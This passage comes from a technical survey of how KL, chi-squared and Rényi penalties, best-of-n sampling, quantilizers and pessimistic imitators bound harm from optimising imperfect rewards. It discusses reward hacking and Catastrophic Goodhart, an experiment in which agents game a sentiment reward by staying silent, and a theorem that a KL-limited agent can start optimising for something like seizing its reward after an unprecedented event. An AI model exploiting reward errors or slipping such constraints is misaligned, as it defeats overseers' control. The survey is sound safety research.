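For the first of these shifts, χ²(Q‖P) is about 0.001²/10⁻¹⁸, or 10¹². Chi-squared divides by the base probability instead of taking a logarithm, so it becomes extremely large when mass moves to very rare outcomes.

It also gives a bound on the mean. The change in expected harm is the sum over outcomes of (Q(x) − P(x)) × (h(x) − E_P[h]), since subtracting a constant from h changes nothing. Divide the first factor by √P(x) and multiply the second by it. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

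|E_Q[h] − E_P[h]| ≤ √(χ²(Q‖P) × Var_P(h)).

With the heavy-tailed base and a chi-squared of at most 0.01, the mean can change by at most 0.087. Under the same chi-squared limit, Q could put a probability of only about 10⁻¹⁰ on harms above one million, which would add 0.00015 to the mean. The bound on the change in the mean can be loose. For the shift with a chi-squared of 10¹², the bound is 866,000, while the actual change is 1,500.

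The chi-squared bound also fails when the base distribution has infinite variance. Suppose harm exceeds t with probability t^(−1.5) for t ≥ 1, which gives a mean of 3 and an infinite variance. Raising the probability of harm above 10⁸ to 10⁻⁷ increases the mean from 3 to 33, with a chi-squared divergence of only 0.01. Raising the probability of harm above 10¹² to 10⁻¹¹ increases the mean by the same amount, with a divergence of only 0.0001.

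A Rényi divergence of order above 2 can bound expected harm even when the second moment is infinite. By Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, a bound of order α needs a finite moment of order α/(α − 1). Order 2, which corresponds to chi-squared, needs the second moment. Order 4 needs only the moment of order 4/3, which is finite for the distribution with tail t^(−1.5). *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also assumes a finite moment of order α/(α − 1) when solving for the policy that maximises reward under a limit on Rényi divergence. None of these bounds covers an error in the base distribution.

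### Reward errors under a KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies the heavy-tail argument to RLHF. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail probability shrinks more slowly than every exponential. The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is a response's true utility and X is the reward model's error. The KL penalty is supposed to keep the trained model where X is small on average. But the paper proves that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, another distribution can have an arbitrarily large mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first. One example starts with a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail falls like t⁻³, and raises the probability of values above t to t^(−0.8). As t grows, the mean goes to infinity and the KL divergence goes to zero.

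They then construct a language model that achieves this one token at a time. If the error is heavy-tailed and the utility is not, such a model can have an enormous proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model and no more true utility. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that such models exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and his co-authors think ordinary training with a fixed penalty weight is more likely to increase both reward and KL. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed value, because the model can then gain reward by making its rare exploits more extreme without increasing KL.

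If error and utility are independent and both have thin tails, the result reverses. When utility has no upper limit, the true utility of the optimal policy grows without bound as the penalty weight β goes to zero. The optimal policy multiplies the base probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^{U/β}, which is e^{V/β} × e^{X/β}, so with independence it favours high utility as strongly as if there were no error. (The argument needs tails thinner than exponential, such as normal ones. With exponential tails, no optimal policy exists once β is small enough.)

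Selecting for a high proxy score can fail even when errors have thin tails, if the errors depend on V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and the error is zero otherwise. The proxy is unbiased at every value of V, and its errors have thin tails. Yet as the proxy score required for selection rises, most of the selected responses have large errors, and the average of V approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but among responses with large errors, those with V near 1 are more likely to be selected.) The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seem to have thin tails, but earlier experiments found that true performance fell under heavy optimisation. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains the fall.

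### Chi-squared penalties in practice

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the chi-squared bound to limit the damage from an imperfect reward. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Let each gain be the improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the base. Their theorem is

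true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

where χ² compares the states and actions that the optimised policy visits with those that the base policy visits. The proof applies the chi-squared bound to the standardised proxy minus r times the standardised true reward. This difference is the part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for, and its variance under the base is 1 − r².

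With r = 0.9 and a chi-squared of 1, the subtracted term is 0.44. A proxy gain of 1 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.63, but a proxy gain of 0.4 does not guarantee any true gain. If the developers know r, they can calculate the right side without knowing the true reward, so they can train the policy to maximise it. However, for every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy would improve both rewards but no policy makes the right side positive.

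The experiments tested the penalties in a traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator, a simulator of insulin dosing, RLHF, and a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. In RLHF, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one served as the proxy. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs for the best variant and strength of each penalty.

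| Environment | No penalty | Base policy | Best KL penalty | Best chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato grid world | 2.35 | 5.86 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

Having a penalty matters far more than which divergence it uses. Without a penalty, every policy did worse than its base policy. Chi-squared clearly beat KL only in the grid world, and KL did better in the pandemic simulator. In RLHF the difference was 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 between KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the penalty strength by looking at the true reward, which developers usually cannot do, but they found that chi-squared works over a wider range of strengths, which would help in practice.

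A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), objects that this method still optimises against one fixed proxy, and proposes instead training the policy against the worst proxy that has the same correlation with the true reward.

### Best-of-n sampling

Developers can also raise reward without further training by drawing n responses from the base model and keeping the one with the highest score. Several papers treated the KL divergence of this best-of-n policy from the base as exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-N Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that this formula is only an upper bound. For n = 100, the bound is about 3.6 nats. Mroueh's corresponding bound for chi-squared divergence is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which is about 49 for the same n.

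If rewards under the base are sub-Gaussian, the KL bound limits the gain from best-of-100 to 2.7 standard deviations. If they have the t⁻³ tail, KL gives no limit, but the chi-squared bound limits the mean to 7.6, and the actual mean is about 6.3. Measured by KL, best-of-100 is about a hundred times as far from the base as the shift that raised the mean to 1,500. The chi-squared divergence is 49 for best-of-100 and 10¹² for the shift, which correctly ranks the shift as the larger change in the mean. Best-of-n is relatively safe here because it multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most n.

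Zhang and colleagues extend such bounds to sub-Weibull rewards, whose tails fall at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ. When θ is below 1, KL divergence can fail to bound the gain in mean reward. They bound this gain by a constant plus a multiple of (Rényi divergence + constant)^(1/θ), for any order above 1. For best-of-n, the bound grows like (ln n)^(1/θ), so the gain cannot be extremely large at a moderate n. The constants keep the bound from going to zero with the divergence, so it is not a continuity result. The chi-squared bound is a continuity result for every sub-Weibull reward, since all such rewards have finite variance. It also covers the t⁻³ tail, which is too heavy to be sub-Weibull.

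Best-of-n can also be unsafe when rewards are bounded. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) assumes bounded rewards and a reward model whose mean squared error under the base policy is ε². It compares each method with a good target policy whose chi-squared divergence from the base is at most C − 1. For any sampling-and-scoring method, and any C from 16 up to the largest possible value, there is a problem on which the method falls short of such a target by at least ¼ε√C, which is 0.25 when C = 100 and ε = 0.1. The paper also proves that best-of-n gets worse once n is too large, and proposes a sampling method with a chi-squared penalty that avoids this.

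Even when scores are normally distributed, and their thin tails keep the expected score under control, the accuracy that the user cares about can collapse. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies questions with right and wrong answers. If correct answers have the higher average score but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, accuracy first rises with the number of samples, n, and then falls towards zero, because the highest scores come mostly from wrong answers. The turning point is roughly n = exp(a²/(2b²)), where a is the difference in means and b the difference in standard deviations. With a = 1, it is about 3,000 samples for b = 0.25, but only 7 for b = 0.5.

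### Whether real rewards and harms have heavy tails

KL is good enough if real rewards are bounded or thin-tailed, and there is some evidence that they are. Kwa and colleagues measured the scores that two open reward models gave to 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues also say that widely used open reward models often appear thin-tailed on ordinary prompts.

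Random sampling can easily miss very rare outputs. If one text in a million received an extreme score, 16,000 samples would miss it 98% of the time. So Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring token sequences, using an optimisation method designed for attacks on language models. A model that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base model and gain only about 0.026 in average reward. The sequence was extremely improbable and its score was not especially high, which is the opposite of what catastrophic Goodhart requires. Kwa and colleagues note that a stronger search might find worse sequences.

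Zhang and colleagues later trained a model to exploit a newer reward model by searching directly over tokens, which can produce nonsense with very high scores. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavy upper tail, and a separate reward model's rating of the same outputs first rose and then fell. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, the two ratings rose together and levelled off. The same pattern appeared in another experiment, where they made the tails heavy artificially by raising each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. The Rényi penalties may have done better partly because they were stronger, since Zhang and colleagues gave every penalty the same weight and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL.

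Harm always has an upper limit in some sense, since a language model with a maximum output length can produce only finitely many texts, and any physical loss is finite. But the limit may be too high to give a useful guarantee. If we cap harm in the t⁻³ example at one billion, the shift still raises the mean to about 1,500. The bound M × TV now applies, but it allows an increase of one million.

Developers can impose a lower ceiling by clipping the reward. This may do no damage when the reward is a proxy that was never the real goal. Researchers who train agents on Atari games, for example, routinely clip score changes to the range from −1 to 1. Kwa and colleagues warn against clipping where the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as in finance. A trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to an enormous one.

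## Guarantees that rest on likelihood ratios

Suppose a policy makes no outcome more than C times as likely as a trusted distribution does. Its expected harm is then at most C times that of the trusted distribution, however heavy the tail of the harm. Best-of-n sampling from the trusted distribution meets this condition with C = n. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed the quantilizer around this guarantee.

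Taylor proposed quantilizers as an alternative to agents that maximise expected utility, because a maximiser can exploit whatever its utility function leaves out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of the proposal, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution P over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and samples from the best fraction q of P. It imitates P when q = 1, and gets closer to always choosing the best action that P allows as q shrinks.

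### The quantilizer's bound

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes out the rule in full. Go down the ranking from the top until the actions have a total probability of at least q under P. Each of these actions gets probability P(a)/q, except the last, which gets whatever is left to make the total one. That remainder is never more than P(a)/q, because the total under P had already reached q. All other actions get zero. So no action is more than 1/q times as likely as it is under P, and for any cost c that is never negative,

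expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ Σ (P(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under P.

With q = 0.01, the expected cost is at most 100 times that of the trusted source. The designers only need the trusted source's expected cost to be small, and don't have to know or bound the cost function.

A cap on the ratio is also necessary for a guarantee this general. Suppose a policy takes some action t times as often as P does. If only that action has a cost, the policy's expected cost is t times P's. The smallest constant that works for every nonnegative cost is therefore the largest likelihood ratio, and if the policy takes an action that P never takes, no constant works. Carey points out that in a continuous space of actions, every agent that settles on a single action has this problem, including agents that maximise a weighted sum of reward and similarity to demonstrations. Taylor proved that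 the quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility among policies that stay within a given cap.

The guarantee requires costs that are never negative. If the utility function also omits large benefits, these can cancel large harms in P's average, and the quantilizer may keep the harms and drop the benefits. Carey extends the bound to this case, showing that if the omitted effects are worth at most c for any action and average at least −k under P, they average at least −(k + (1 − q)c)/q under the quantilizer. For example, suppose half of P's actions have an omitted benefit of 1,000 and the other half an omitted harm of 1,000, so that k = 0 and c = 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 might choose only from the harmful half, and its average would then equal the bound of −1,000. If the omitted benefits have no upper limit, only pure imitation (q = 1) has a guarantee.

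Carey also tested quantilizers that learned from recorded human play in a driving task, a hopping-robot task and a pinball game. In all three, an agent trained to maximise a flawed reward exploited the flaw and scored badly on the true goal. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was pinball, the only task where the theory gives a guarantee. The guarantee applies to exact sampling from the best part of P, whereas these quantilizers were neural networks that imitated a limited number of recordings. Pinball had 380 recordings, so the best 1% was about four games.

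### Replacing the trusted base with a learned one

Nobody can write down the distribution of actions that a careful person would take, so in practice the base would be a model trained on human behaviour. Suppose the learned base Q follows the trusted distribution P with probability 0.999 and otherwise takes a catastrophic action that has probability zero under P. TV and forward KL are both about 0.001, so Q looks like an excellent copy by either measure, but reverse KL is infinite.

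If the catastrophic action ranks first, as it might by exploiting an error in the utility function, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that samples from Q takes it 10% of the time (0.001/0.01). With q = 0.001 or less, the quantilizer would always take it. The theorem still holds for Q, since 0.1 is 100 times 0.001. But the designers wanted a bound relative to P, and that bound is zero because P's probability of catastrophe is zero.

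If the cost never exceeds M, we can apply the quantilizer's bound to Q and then the earlier TV bound for expected values:

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × (expected cost under P + M × TV(P, Q)).

The guarantee is continuous under TV, but it multiplies the error by 1/q and by the largest possible cost. The example attains this bound. To keep the probability of catastrophe below one in a million with q = 0.01, the designers would need a TV error below 10⁻⁸.

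A bound on the ratio of Q to P does much better. If Q(a) ≤ (1 + η)P(a) for every action, then

expected cost ≤ ((1 + η)/q) × expected cost under P.

With η = 0.1 and q = 0.01, the factor rises from 100 to 110, and the cost needs no ceiling.

A real model might satisfy the ratio bound except for a small amount of probability. If Q(A) ≤ (1 + η)P(A) + δ for every event A, the expected cost is at most (1/q) × ((1 + η) × expected cost under P + δM). Differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the output of a computation, uses the same kind of condition. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) explains that under the strict form of differential privacy, the probability of any bad outcome increases by at most a fixed factor, while the relaxed form adds a δ, which allows a complete loss of privacy with probability δ. In the catastrophic example, η is zero and δ is 0.001,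 so all the danger comes from δ.

Rényi divergences of finite order fall between these two conditions. *Renyi Differential Privacy* works out the case of order 10 and a divergence of 0.1. An event with probability 0.5 under one distribution can then have probability at most 0.586 under the other. For an event of probability 0.001 the limit is 0.00218, and for one in a million it is 4.36 in a million. The bound lets the probability grow by a larger factor for rarer events, but an impossible event stays impossible. Suppose the divergence of Q from the trusted distribution P satisfies this bound, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 uses Q in place of P. An event with probability one in a million under P then has probability at most 0.00044 under the quantilizer, compared with at most 0.0001 if Q were an exact copy of P.

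Designers can get a ratio bound from TV if P gives every action a substantial probability. Since Q(a) − P(a) is at most TV, the ratio Q(a)/P(a) is at most 1 + TV/P(a). If every action has probability at least 0.01 under P, a TV error of 0.001 gives η ≤ 0.1. *On Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (2015) proves bounds of this type for Rényi divergences of every order on a finite set. These bounds fail when P gives an action zero probability, and they are useless for long texts, like the earlier bound on KL in terms of TV.

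A small KL can also understate how far a model's likelihood ratios are from 1. *Contraction of Rényi Divergences for Discrete Channels* (2026) considers two distributions whose ratio is 1 plus a small multiple t of some function. As t shrinks, divergences of finite order, including KL, shrink roughly in proportion to t², but the logarithm of the largest ratio shrinks roughly in proportion to t. Reducing KL by a factor of 100 therefore reduces η only by a factor of about 10, even for these well-behaved errors.

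### Extra actions and missing actions

The ratio bound limits how large Q can be relative to P but not the reverse, so it matters whether the learned base adds an action or leaves one out. TV does not distinguish between these two errors. In the second row of the table, Q omits an action that P takes with probability 0.001 and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

| Error in the learned base | TV | Forward KL(P‖Q) | Reverse KL(Q‖P) | Largest ratio Q/P | Cost limit for q = 0.01 |
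|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.001 on an action P never takes | 0.001 | 0.001 | infinite | infinite | none, unless cost has a ceiling |
| Omits an action P takes with probability 0.001 | 0.001 | infinite | 0.001 | 1.001 | 100.1 times P's cost |

The omission hardly affects safety, but it can hurt performance, because the quantilizer can never choose the missing action. It causes more trouble for agents trained with a KL penalty. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes a base policy whose average action reached 60% of optimal performance. As the researchers narrowed the spread of actions around that average, the KL terms and the gradients exploded, training became unstable, and returns stalled or collapsed.

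A narrow base is not automatically safe either. If Q keeps only one of P's actions, and that action has probability 0.001 under P, the largest ratio Q/P is 1,000.

### What a KL budget allows

Developers of language models usually limit KL(π‖Q) instead, where π is the policy they are training and Q is the base model. A quantilizer also satisfies a KL limit, since its KL from its base is at most ln(1/q), or 4.6 nats for q = 0.01. But a KL limit is much weaker than a cap on the ratio. A policy within 4.6 nats of its base can raise the probability of an event from 10⁻²⁰ to about 11%, whereas the quantilizer can raise it to at most 10⁻¹⁸.

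A policy that follows the base distribution conditioned on an event of base probability p makes that event certain, and its KL divergence from the base is exactly ln(1/p) nats. A limit of 10 nats therefore lets a policy make any event certain if its base probability is at least 1 in 22,026. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a paper on training with automatic checks of correctness, likewise notes that its KL bound implies a low probability of reward hacking only if that probability is low under the base and the KL bound is also small.

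When the learned base gives a catastrophic action probability 0.001, a policy that always takes that action has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the base. A policy only 1 nat from the base can take the action with probability 22%. Both policies have infinite KL divergence from the trusted source.

The same thing happens when developers use a penalty of weight β instead of a fixed budget. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, shows that the optimal policy, described in the previous section, multiplies the odds between two outputs by exp(difference in reward/β). If the catastrophic action has reward 1, everything else has reward 0, and β is 0.1, the odds of catastrophe increase by a factor of e¹⁰, which raises its probability from 0.1% to about 96%. Some developers also reset the base to the current policy during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement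 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calculates that k rounds of this have the same optimum as one round with weight β/k, so the amplification should be stronger still. In its experiments, however, resets led to higher true reward than a single round. The paper attributes this to how training proceeds rather than to the optimum.

### Two small divergences and an infinite one

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* for bases that imitate a trusted source. Their Proposition 1 shows that for any ε > 0, there are a policy π, a learned base Q and a trusted source P such that KL(π‖Q) and KL(P‖Q) are both at most ε but KL(π‖P) is infinite.

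The proof uses a pair of coins like the one in the first section. P never lands heads, while π and Q each land heads with probability ε/2, for ε up to 1. KL(π‖Q) is zero and KL(P‖Q) is less than ε, but KL(π‖P) is infinite. The policy π is the same as the learned base Q, so the failure requires no optimisation.

Training a model Q on data from P reduces KL(P‖Q), and the penalty keeps KL(π‖Q) small. Developers can therefore make both divergences small and still have no bound on how far the policy π is from P, the source they trust.

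### Why more training data may not help

The proposition shows that a bad learned base can exist, and Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows that an idealised learner always produces one, in a specific sense. The learner is Solomonoff induction, a Bayesian method that considers every computable predictor of the next action and gives a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ) to a predictor whose program is ℓ bits long. It observes a long record of trusted human actions and then predicts what the humans would do next.

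Now suppose an unprecedented event E happens, meaning one that has never occurred in the record. The theorem states that for any target below the best achievable utility, some policy exceeds the target at a total KL cost of at most Δ bits relative to the imitator. The number Δ is the sum of a small constant and the lengths of three shortest programs. One program computes the utility function and another recognises E. The third computes the target value times the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. (The printed theorem divides Δ by log 2. The proof gives the slightly stronger bound of Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.)

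To prove this, Cohen and colleagues construct a modified version of each predictor in the mixture. It predicts exactly as the original does until E happens, and from then on it predicts that the humans will follow a high-utility policy. The modification adds at most Δ bits to the program, so the modified predictor has at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's prior weight. Data seen before E doesn't change the ratio of their weights, because their predictions are identical until then. When E happens, the modified predictors together hold more than 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-utility policy gives it, so the KL is at most Δ bits.

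The argument bounds a likelihood ratio as well as KL, so replacing the KL budget with a cap on that ratio would not help if the cap still allowed a factor of 2^Δ.

Extra training data affects Δ mainly because simple events that occur in the data are no longer unprecedented, so the next unprecedented event takes a longer program to describe. This effect is extremely slow because the event "time step T has arrived" is always unprecedented, and some very large values of T, such as ten to the power of a million, have short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues use a known theorem to show that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent with a fixed lifetime budget can imitate the humans without using any of the budget until such an event happens, and then use all of it.

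If Δ were 100 bits, for example, the agent would need 69 nats. A training setup that allows 0.1 nats per token provides that much after 690 tokens.

Whether the high-utility policy is dangerous depends on the utility function, and the theorem does not establish which policies are harmful. Cohen and colleagues assume, citing earlier work, that near-maximal utility would require unsafe behaviour, such as seizing control of the reward. The theorem also applies to an uncomputable learner. Neural networks may have some of the same bias towards simple explanations, but nobody has shown that they assign this much probability to an agent that suddenly starts to optimise.

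### Why a TV limit doesn't solve the problem

Cohen and colleagues also consider limiting the TV between the policy and the base, and find that this can fail even when the base is a perfect copy of the trusted source. Their Theorem 2 states that if a policy maximises utility under a TV limit, every action it takes more often than the base does is optimal for that utility. If the policy raised the probability of any other action, it could increase its utility without increasing TV by moving a little of that probability to an optimal action, so it would not be the best policy under the limit.

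A TV-limited agent thus moves as much probability as the limit allows to the actions that score highest, even if the trusted source never takes them. A finite KL from P rules those actions out. This is a good reason to prefer KL when the base is exact and the worst actions have probability zero. But a TV limit of 0.01 keeps the added probability of catastrophe to at most one percentage point, while a KL limit of 10 nats lets an event with a base probability of 1 in 22,000 become certain. If the trusted source takes a harmful action very rarely instead of never, a tight TV limit may therefore be safer than a loose KL limit.

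### A test with a language model

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the theory on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that was close to the state of the art then but is far behind it now. In each conversation, one copy of Mixtral played the student and the agent played the teacher. The agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a sentiment classifier rated each student reply. The unmodified Mixtral served as the base, and the agent's design enforced a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation. They trained three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

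The agents learned to say nothing, because the student tends to be silent when the teacher is, and an empty reply counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. Agents with a budget of 20 nats used much of it early in the conversation to establish this pattern, and continuing it then used very little. They also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies and so increased their reward. Agents with 10 nats established the pattern less reliably.

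GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and judged which was better and which was more complex or unpredictable. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the policy with less optimisation.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

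When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation and kept the total KL budget fixed, the allowance per token halved. But empty replies stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. They conclude that developers should track total KL instead of KL per token.

They also argue that the learned base did not match its own training data. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and they doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. This is a guess, because they could not measure the true frequency. Once a transcript contains several empty turns, more of them may well be the most likely continuation in real data too, so it is weak evidence of an error that later silences use little of the budget, and the amount the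 first few silences use is a better test.

The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can find simple behaviour to which a base model gives too much probability. The theorem also depends on behaviour being simple because it maximises reward. The experiment does not test this, because silence is simple for other reasons. The conference version, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), still describes the systems of the time as too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

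### What would restore the guarantee

The exact difference between the two divergences shows what the learned base would have to satisfy:

KL(π‖P) = KL(π‖Q) + the average under π of ln(Q(x)/P(x)).

This follows from writing π/P as (π/Q) × (Q/P) and taking logarithms. The average in the last term is over the policy's own outputs. A model may overrate almost nothing on typical human data, but a policy that optimises reward can move to the outputs where the overrating is worst. Since an average is never more than the maximum,

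KL(π‖P) ≤ KL(π‖Q) + ln max(Q(x)/P(x)).

If the learned base Q never assigns an output a probability more than 10% higher than the trusted source P does, a budget of 10 nats relative to Q is a budget of at most 10.1 nats relative to P.

A weaker condition is enough if the developers accept a larger multiple of the budget. Applying the Donsker–Varadhan inequality from the previous section to ln(Q/P) gives

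KL(π‖P) ≤ 2 KL(π‖Q) + ln(1 + χ²(Q‖P)).

More generally, the last term can be a Rényi divergence of Q from P of any order α > 1, if the factor 2 is changed to α/(α − 1). As α grows, this factor approaches 1 and the bound approaches the one that uses the largest likelihood ratio. *Shifted Composition III* (2024) derives a weak triangle inequality for KL as a limiting case of one for Rényi divergences.

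All these bounds require Q to give zero probability to any output that has zero probability under P, and ordinary training does not enforce this. The training loss is the average of −ln Q(x) over data from P. If a model puts 0.001 on a forbidden action, the loss rises by only 0.001 nats per example, because slightly less probability remains for everything else. The data contain no examples of the forbidden action, so the loss does not depend on where the missing probability went. A forward KL of κ nats limits the total probability of forbidden actions to 1 − e^(−κ), or about κ when κ is small, but a quantilizer can then multiply that probability by 1/q. A better coverage profile would not help either, because it measures how often the model gives far too little probability to the trusted source's outputs.

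Bayesian imitation also bounds the wrong ratio. If the mixture Q gives the trusted source P a weight of w, then Q(x) ≥ w × P(x) for every x, so P/Q can never exceed 1/w. The guarantee needs a limit on Q/P, which the mixture doesn't provide, because any other plausible model in it can add probability to actions that P never takes.

### The pessimistic imitator

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that limits Q/P. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually sum to less than one, and the imitator asks the demonstrator to act with the remaining probability.

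Suppose there are three plausible models and three actions, the last of which is catastrophic. The models give the actions probabilities of (0.6, 0.4, 0), (0.5, 0.499, 0.001) and (0.7, 0.3, 0). An equal mixture would give the catastrophic action a probability of about 0.0003, which an optimiser could amplify. The pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any model gives it, so the actions get 0.5, 0.3 and 0, and it asks for help the other 20% of the time.

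If the true demonstrator P is among the plausible models, the lowest probability they assign to an action is never more than P's. For the pessimistic imitator Q, the ratio Q/P is therefore at most 1 and its logarithm at most zero, so KL(π‖P) ≤ KL(π‖Q). Any policy within a KL budget relative to Q is also within that budget relative to P. Likewise, a quantilizer that samples from Q takes no action with more than 1/q times the probability P gives it, except for the actions the demonstrator takes when the quantilizer asks for help.

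The proof depends on P staying in the set. A model belongs to the set if its posterior weight is at least α times the total weight of all models that are at least as likely, so a posterior weight of α is always enough. The inverse of P's posterior weight starts at 1/w, where w is P's prior weight, and does not rise on average when the data come from P. By Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole sequence, the probability that this inverse ever exceeds 1/α is at most α/w. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, P stays in the set forever with probability at least 0.999.

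A smaller α makes the imitator safer, but then more models stay in the set and it asks for help more often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of its probabilities of asking, added up over all time, have an expected total of at most

(number of actions) × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

The requests for help therefore become rarer, though they may never stop. In a toy example, the imitator recommends restaurants to the clients of a travel agency and chooses among about half a million models, with α = 10⁻¹⁴. If the models start with equal weight, the formula gives a bound of about 2 × 10⁵⁰. In 20 simulations of 32,768 steps, each with about 12,000 client requests, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit over unsuitable recommendations. The bound is far too loose to predict how much supervision the imitator needs.

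Asking for help also slightly weakens the safety guarantee over long periods. If the imitator asks with probability θ at some step, then an action's total probability, including when the demonstrator chooses it, is at most (1 + θ) times P's. These factors multiply over the steps, and the limit on the cubes of θ means that the KL from the demonstrator can grow as fast as t^(2/3), where t is the number of steps. The KL per step therefore goes to zero, but the total may not stay bounded. For a fixed number of steps, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that an event's probability under the imitator goes to zero as its probability under the demonstrator does. Their bound shrinks only like the inverse cube of a logarithm, so it is useful only for extremely rare events. These results hold while P stays in the set, and they assume that the world responds to an action the same way whoever chose it.

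Cohen and colleagues propose the pessimistic imitator as the base for a KL-limited optimiser. The plausible models may differ so much that every action gets probability zero, so the optimiser must be able to defer to a human instead of acting. Limiting its KL divergence from a human demonstrator may also rule out strategies that no human would consider, including good ones. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which inspired this imitator, instead describes an agent that pursues reward under pessimistic assumptions and asks a mentor for help less and less often. The paper argues informally that this agent should do better than some mentors.

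Nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator at a useful scale. The exact version needs a posterior over a vast class of models, and α has to be well below the prior weight of a demonstrator whom the designers cannot describe. One approximation is to train several networks and use the lowest probability that any of them gives each action. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. If every network mistakenly gives the catastrophic action a probability of 0.001, the minimum is also 0.001, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can again take that action 10% of the time.

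## Guarantees over unlimited time and outcomes the model leaves out

A quantilizer is at risk when its learned base gives probability to actions that the trusted source never takes. A designer's predictive model of a system may have the opposite flaw and give zero probability to an event that can happen. A rare omitted event hardly matters over a few steps, but over unlimited time it can make the system certain to fail, even if the system was proved perfectly safe under the model.

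Suppose a Markov chain has two states, safe and failed, and never leaves the failed state. When the system is safe, its probability of failing at the next step is 0 in the learned model Q and δ = 0.0001 in reality, P. The true probability that a safe system fails within T steps is 1 − (1 − δ)^T.

| Steps | Failure probability in the model | True failure probability | Reverse KL over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
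| 100 | 0 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 9.5% | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 63.2% | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 99.995% | 10.0 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 100% | infinite |

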